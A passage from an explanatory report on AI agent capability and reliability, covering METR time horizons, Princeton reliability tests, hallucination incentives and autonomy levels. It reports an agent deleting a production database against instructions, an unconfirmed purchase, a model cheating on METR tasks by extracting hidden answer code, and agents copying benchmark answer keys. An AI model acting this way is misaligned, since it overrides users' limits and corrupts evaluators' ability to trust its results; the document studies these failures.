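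The two companies weakened this clause in October 2025. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed the claim. In April 2026 they announced that they had revised the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

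By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, claiming AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, which would have needed a definition of AGI to assess it.

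## METR's time horizons: how far a model gets at 50% and at 80% success

When Brockman and Huang announced AGI, neither specified how long a task a model can finish by itself, or how often it succeeds. The best-known attempt to measure both comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon combines autonomy with reliability, because the model has to finish tasks without help and succeed at the given rate.

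### Timing people, then models

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks in its current suite, METR has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

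The model then attempts the same tasks several times each, about eight times in the original paper and six times now, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which success falls from near 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the logarithms of t and h, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

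T(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times are also new to each task. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

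The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear criteria for success or having to coordinate with others in real time. Their longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

A horizon for software also doesn't carry over to other fields. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. He estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

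Kwa has more confidence in the trend than in any single value. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so it distorts the trend less than the individual values. He and his colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In his January 2026 note, he estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. But his colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR systematically misjudges their length, it also misjudges how much progress accelerated in 2025.

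### Two models worked through

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, so the slope β is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585. With this slope, each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a third.

The same curve gives a horizon for 99% success. The term in brackets becomes 1/99, so the horizon is 289 minutes × (1/99)^(1/0.585), or about seven seconds. A model that has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person half a working day would then have a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

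For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the ratio between the two horizons is 5.2 and the slope is about 0.845, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by 44%. The implied 99% horizon is about four minutes, much longer than the earlier seven seconds but still far shorter than 16 hours.

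These 99% figures are too uncertain to plan around. METR doesn't publish them, and they depend on the shape of the curve at a success rate where it can't be checked against METR's data. The figure for Mythos is especially uncertain because its 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were longer and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would have to be flatter, which would make the 99% horizon shorter. With a 50% horizon of 32 hours, the slope would drop to 0.59 and the 99% horizon to about 50 seconds.

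The 80% horizons also need some caution, because METR takes them from the same curve as the 50% horizons instead of estimating them separately. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. Kwa acknowledges this and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then declines exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

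p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is now a half-life. This helps explain why a model that can do one day's work can't necessarily keep going for a second day. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's curve has one adjustable number instead of two, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Ord compared this with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise in the data. The curve fits the two later models less well.

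| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's estimate | 4 h 49 min | At least 16 h |
| 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 27 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.09 | 0.19 or less |
| 80% horizon under the half-life model | 1 h 33 min | 5 h 9 min, if the 50% horizon is 16 h |
| 99% horizon under METR's curve | 7 seconds | 4 min, if the 50% horizon is 16 h |
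| 99% horizon under the half-life model | 4 min | 14 min, if the 50% horizon is 16 h |

Both models fail more often on fairly short tasks than Ord would expect from their 50% horizons. One possible explanation, which he raises, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. The model then tends to fail at difficult tasks even when they are short, and to succeed at easy ones even when they are long. As tasks get longer, its average success rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the table.

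METR's data support this explanation. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities. So a 50% success rate reflects a jagged profile at least as much as inconsistency.

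The fitting method may also explain part of the mismatch. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note by METR (2026), Alexander Barry explains that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of these, the whole curve flattens to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Errors in estimated task lengths also tend to lower 80% horizons.

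A third possibility is that the risk of failure really declines during a task, perhaps because an agent that has understood the task correctly is past the part where it was most likely to fail. Ord thought that deviations from his curve might reveal something like this. But mixed difficulty and fitting problems could produce the same pattern, so the ratios alone are poor evidence for it.

The two slopes also don't show that Mythos is the steadier model. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too flat. The Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction and come from an older set of tasks, while the Mythos figures don't. Barry also tested the different curves on tasks he had left out of the fitting, and a logistic curve with one slope for all the models made the best predictions. This suggests that much of the difference between individual slopes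 is noise.

### How errors accumulate, and what repairing them changes

Ord suggests that success may decline exponentially because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one ruins the result. If errors are independent, an agent's chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, after 693 steps at 99.9%, and after about 6,900 steps at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lengthens the horizon about tenfold. This is one way that improvements too small to notice in a single answer could produce very fast growth in horizons.

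Repairing mistakes can make just as much difference. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an unrepaired mistake, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Someone who measured only its mistake rate would badly underestimate how far it could get.

Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up early, or submitted an answer without checking it, in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat biased against o1, because it had solved the easier tasks and its failures were on harder ones.

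Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes lowered the per-step accuracy of models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, which did reason first, still had relatively stable accuracy at the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider its answer isn't a safe remedy, since it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. To find out whether self-correction helps, testers have to count the correct answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

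Humans may handle long tasks better than the agents that Ord examined. The people in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people catch more of their own mistakes. However, Ord notes that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would make it decline more slowly than an exponential even if each person's failure rate were constant.

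### Why METR reports the 50% horizon

Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is far too low a standard for showing that a machine can do a job. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. Kwa thinks that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR's whole suite has 228. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If a bug made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero.

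METR also argues that the choice of success level makes little difference to the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so METR expects higher levels to show a similar trend. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR derives both horizons from the same curve for each model. Even if the trends are parallel, users who need higher reliability have to wait longer. Ord calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months and a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

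Kwa concedes most of what Marcus's objection implies for users. He writes that a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are damaging and hard to detect. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human effort, since the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix.

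The 50% horizon is a reasonable way to track progress but a bad guide to what one can leave to a machine, except where failures are easy to detect. A programmer with good automatic tests, for example, can throw away a failed attempt and lose very little. Even then, running the model again will often not help, because a given model fails many tasks every time.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's suite has almost too few long tasks to measure the newest models. The current version, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only 5 of these have measured human times. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more when METR tested Mythos, and it gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's 50% horizon. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and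 leaves models above that level out of its trend, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does in its own projections. The Mythos estimate may also be low because METR tested an early version, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April.

The small number of tasks was already a problem before Mythos. A critique from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models had progressed that year. Barry found that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when he excluded METR's public tasks. A handful of machine learning problems accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

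More long tasks wouldn't automatically fix the scale, either. Nguyen and Fithian compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI models with the time it takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. Tasks that take weeks could include another flat or steep stretch, but we can't check until someone builds such tasks.

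METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
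|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The first row makes the most sense for someone who wants working software, since a program that passes its tests by copying the answers is useless. But it could underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research.

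METR has not kept up with the releases since then. Its page of estimates, last updated on 8 May with the result for Mythos, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still described the graph as ending with Mythos, so it has no point for Astra. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that its task suite was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest available task at 30 hours and expect going beyond that to be difficult.

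## The Princeton tests: the same task given to an agent five times

METR gives a model each task about six times, but a time horizon merges all of those runs into one curve. To see whether an agent performs consistently from one run to the next, researchers have to look at the runs separately. A group at Princeton University did this with agents built on 15 models and concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

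The tests were partly a response to accidents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without asking its user to confirm, and a chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice. An average success rate does little to reveal the risk of such accidents, because a deleted database and a badly formatted answer each count as one failure.

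### What the agents had to do

The Princeton group used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA are easy for people to understand but laborious to answer, since the agent has to browse the web, run code or open files. The answer must match the correct one exactly, and people typically get more than 90% right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change bookings but must follow the airline's rules. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

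Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also faced five reworded versions of each task, faulty tools, and data in altered formats. After each task, it rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

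Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had to define reliability for regulators. They use twelve metrics in total, but these are the main ones:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on identical runs | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
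| Robustness | Stable results when wording, tools or data formats change | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches the results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Failures that do limited harm | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) |

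The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The group reports safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a very good average.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each have ten tasks and an overall success rate of 90%. Agent A solves nine of the tasks every time and never solves the tenth, while Agent B solves each task 90% of the time. For A, the success rate on a task, p, is either 1 or 0, and (2p − 1)² equals 1 in both cases, so its outcome consistency is 1. For B, p is 0.9 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.8² = 0.64.

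If each agent attempts the same randomly chosen task eight times, A has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, because the result depends only on whether the task is one of the nine it can do. B's chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers call success on every one of k runs pass^k, and success on at least one of them pass@k. The ranking reverses on pass@k, where A stays at 90% and B is almost certain to succeed.

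As with any jagged system, A's user can learn which task not to give it, while B's user has to keep checking everything. But B is easier to improve by running it repeatedly. If its runs are independent, the majority answer of five runs is right 99% of the time, while repeating A's runs gains nothing. Taking a majority works for a factual question, where the user can compare the answers, but not for a refund, because an airline can't issue it five times and then choose the most common result.

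With only five runs per task, an erratic agent looks somewhat more consistent than it is. B would solve some tasks all five times by chance, so its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2 instead of zero.

The formula in the group's first draft was instead too strict. It gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Four successes out of five now score 0.36. Early accounts of the study may therefore give lower consistency figures than the final paper.

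### Two years of progress, by dimension

The dashboard shows how uneven the progress has been. The figures below are averages over the two benchmarks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Most accurate agent | Agent with the highest reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
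| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% | 98% |

Outcome consistency hardly improved. On GAIA alone, Haiku and the most accurate agent both scored 0.84 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, although Haiku solved 12.9% of the questions and the other agent solved 79.2%. Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing the same questions, so a consistency score means little without the accuracy score.

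Each task with mixed results lowers the average by a known amount that depends on whether its five runs split four to one or three to two. The most accurate agent, which scored 0.85, therefore had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of its tasks. For the least consistent agent, which scored 0.55 and solved about half the tasks, the range is 47% to 70%.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs. Another reason is probably that the weaker models fail consistently. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

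The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the newer models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. Several of the newer models reason at length before answering, and models of this kind don't offer the setting, so they ran with their developers' defaults. Some of their inconsistency may therefore come from randomness that the older models didn't have.

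### Broken tools and casual typing

Most agents coped almost perfectly with faulty tools, but the test was gentler than it sounds. The software gave each tool call a 20% chance of being disrupted by a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error. In the paper's printed procedure, the software then retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail for 10.5% of disrupted calls, so only about one call in 50 returns an error to the agent. Changes of format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", also did little damage.

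Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more than tool faults did. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. On GAIA, the agent with the best overall reliability score solved 68.5% of the original questions but only about 53% of the reworded ones, so it kept 77% of its accuracy. It lost about 1% of its accuracy to tool faults. Across the 15 agents, robustness to rewording on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00.

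The same rewording hurt most of the leading models less on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same one. On GAIA, a different reading can lead to a different web search, and each later step builds on the misunderstanding.

The rewritten tasks don't always require quite the same work as the originals. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A printed rewrite mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent has two fewer steps to do. If other rewrites left out a needed detail, an agent could fail because the task was incomplete.

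### Knowing how often it fails, but not when

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration has clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's models. Earlier agents often stated high confidence in work that was wrong.

Discrimination is a separate skill, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. If an agent reports 80% confidence on nearly everything and succeeds 80% of the time, its user learns its average success rate but gets almost no help in choosing which results to check. In recent models, discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA.

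The study's main metric for predictability, the Brier score, combines the two skills. An agent that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents did worse. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. It would have scored about 0.84 if it had reported its average success rate, 80%, every time.

So the Brier score also depends on accuracy, since even this uninformative strategy scores better the further the success rate is above 50%. This complicates Rabanser and colleagues' claim that their metrics are independent of accuracy. The most accurate agent's overall reliability is 0.16 higher than Haiku's. Predictability accounts for about four fifths of that difference, and consistency and robustness together account for the rest.

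The rise from 0.69 to 0.85 halved the shortfall from a perfect score, which doesn't sound small, although the failure rate fell much more, from 83% to 20%. Robustness also had little room to grow, because Haiku already scored 0.92. "Small" seems fair for consistency and discrimination, but not for calibration.

It isn't fair for safety either. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.64 × 0.70, or 0.55. The six agents with the highest overall reliability each completed at least 94% of tasks without a violation, averaged over both benchmarks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, and an unreliable judge can miss some or report violations that didn't happen.

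### The objection that capability will take care of it

Improving accuracy isn't enough to make agents reliable, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that solved every task every time would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones as models improve.

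For consistency, the objection grows stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At a given accuracy, the least consistent agent is one that, like B, succeeds equally often on every task. The minimum consistency is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't be very erratic on those tasks.

The objection is much weaker for robustness and safety. An agent's accuracy on the original wording doesn't limit how much its accuracy can drop when a customer words the request differently. An agent that fails 1% of the time might be misnaming folders or deleting archives when it fails. A system can also break a rule while completing its task, for example by changing the right booking without checking who is asking.

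How much of this matters depends on the agent's autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but the researchers would not accept it as a system that acts without review.

### How far the results reach

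Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and 26 airline tasks are weak evidence for claims about customer service. The group also used only one harness per benchmark, and it ran OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, an older interface that doesn't carry private reasoning from one request to the next. Losing that reasoning hurt OpenAI's models badly on ARC-AGI-3. It may matter less on these tasks, but a different harness could produce a different reliability profile.

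The group also found that agents could open a directory containing a file with GAIA's answers, and that agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. An agent that copies from an answer key looks accurate and very consistent. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version.

The study includes no model released after May 2026, so its figures don't describe Astra. Its last update provides some evidence about the trend. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. On τ-bench, the new models improved slightly.

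### Reasoning problems with small changes

Models can also be sensitive to wording when they only have to solve a problem and give the answer, without using tools. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the variables and constants in some problems from a difficult American mathematics competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems, but its accuracy was 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. A student who understood the method would probably do about equally well on both. The most likely explanation is that the model had seen some of the originals, or very similar problems, in training.

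Irrelevant additions to a prompt can also cause wrong answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added a remark about how much cats sleep to mathematical problems, which more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They had searched for phrases that would cause errors, so a typical irrelevant remark would probably have less effect. If the error rate is low to begin with, doubling it still leaves most answers right.

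When the numbers in a problem change, a model has to redo the calculation, so a drop in its score suggests that it had partly memorised the original. Adding a remark about cats leaves the problem and its answer the same, so a drop there means that the model is easily distracted. Princeton's rewording test is closer to the cat test, and it includes models from 2026. The two mathematical studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

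### Why models state falsehoods confidently

An Air Canada customer once asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his journey. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had only answered a question, and it gave no sign that the answer might be wrong.

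Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered an explanation of such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first part of the explanation concerns the initial training on text. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from plausible false ones, and wherever it can't, it will produce some of the false ones. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so it can only know a birthday if it has memorized it from the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

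Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains when unsure. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
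|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. If a model is instructed to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a right answer should earn one point and a wrong answer should lose three. A guess with a 75% chance of being right then scores zero on average, so guessing raises the average score only when the chance is higher.

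This would remove the reward for bluffing and seems sensible, but it can work only to the extent that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Princeton group found the least consistent progress in this skill, which is called discrimination. A model that is equally confident about everything could respond to the penalty only by answering every question or none. The Princeton ratings concern whole tasks rather than single facts, so models may do better on questions like those in SimpleQA, where GPT-5-thinking-mini evidently declined mostly when it would have been wrong.

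Hallucination has become less common since then, at least by developers' own measurements. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor. These rates depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error, so they are more reliable for comparing two models on the same test than for predicting what a particular user will see. If 4.2% applied to each answer, someone who asked 50 questions would get about two false answers on average and would need a way to identify them.

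## AI agents left to work alone: laboratory research and a small shop

Rabanser and colleagues would accept an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks as an assistant, but not as a system that acts without review. The people who use an agent decide whether anyone reviews its work, so its ability to work without help and its permission to do so need separate measurements. AI research inside the companies that build the models and the running of a small office shop both show the difference well.

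### A scale based on what the user does

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for undersea machines that people operate remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
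|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything, while the user can read its logs and switch it off |

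The names are easy to misread because the operator at level 1 is the person, while OpenAI's Operator agent is an example for level 2. An example for level 5 is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them.

None of these levels requires the agent to be good at its job. A developer could move a weak agent from level 4 to level 5 by deleting the approval button, without improving its work. So the scale mainly describes permission, like the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent's effectiveness separately from its autonomy.

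Even permission is hard to judge from a product's design. Feng and colleagues ask how designers of level-4 agents can prevent "meaningless approvals". If the user clicks "yes" without reading, a level-4 agent is in practice a level-5 agent.

### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how much freedom people grant agents. Its most detailed data come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The study timed each turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

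Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones quickly grew longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that users had been giving existing models less autonomy than the models could handle. It also reports that from August to December, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

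The smooth increase is decent evidence that something besides the models changed, such as users' trust or the ambition of their projects. It is weaker evidence that the models could have handled more, because a long turn may just be slow, and its length doesn't show whether the work was good. Anthropic compares these turns with METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is far longer, but warns that the two figures measure different things. The same model's 80% horizon was much shorter, so users who want better than even odds have a reason to keep checking its work.

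As users gain experience, they seem to replace approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some of the change may be due to selection, because people who distrusted the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test. Checking a contract written by an agent may take a lawyer as much expertise as writing one.

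Permission also depends on what users think an agent will do. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking for help, much as a driverless car can call on remote staff. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops are useful if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic's figures can't show whether they do.

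Anthropic also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in very simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. Claude itself classified the actions. When researchers checked a sample by hand, it had sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

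### OpenAI's automated research intern

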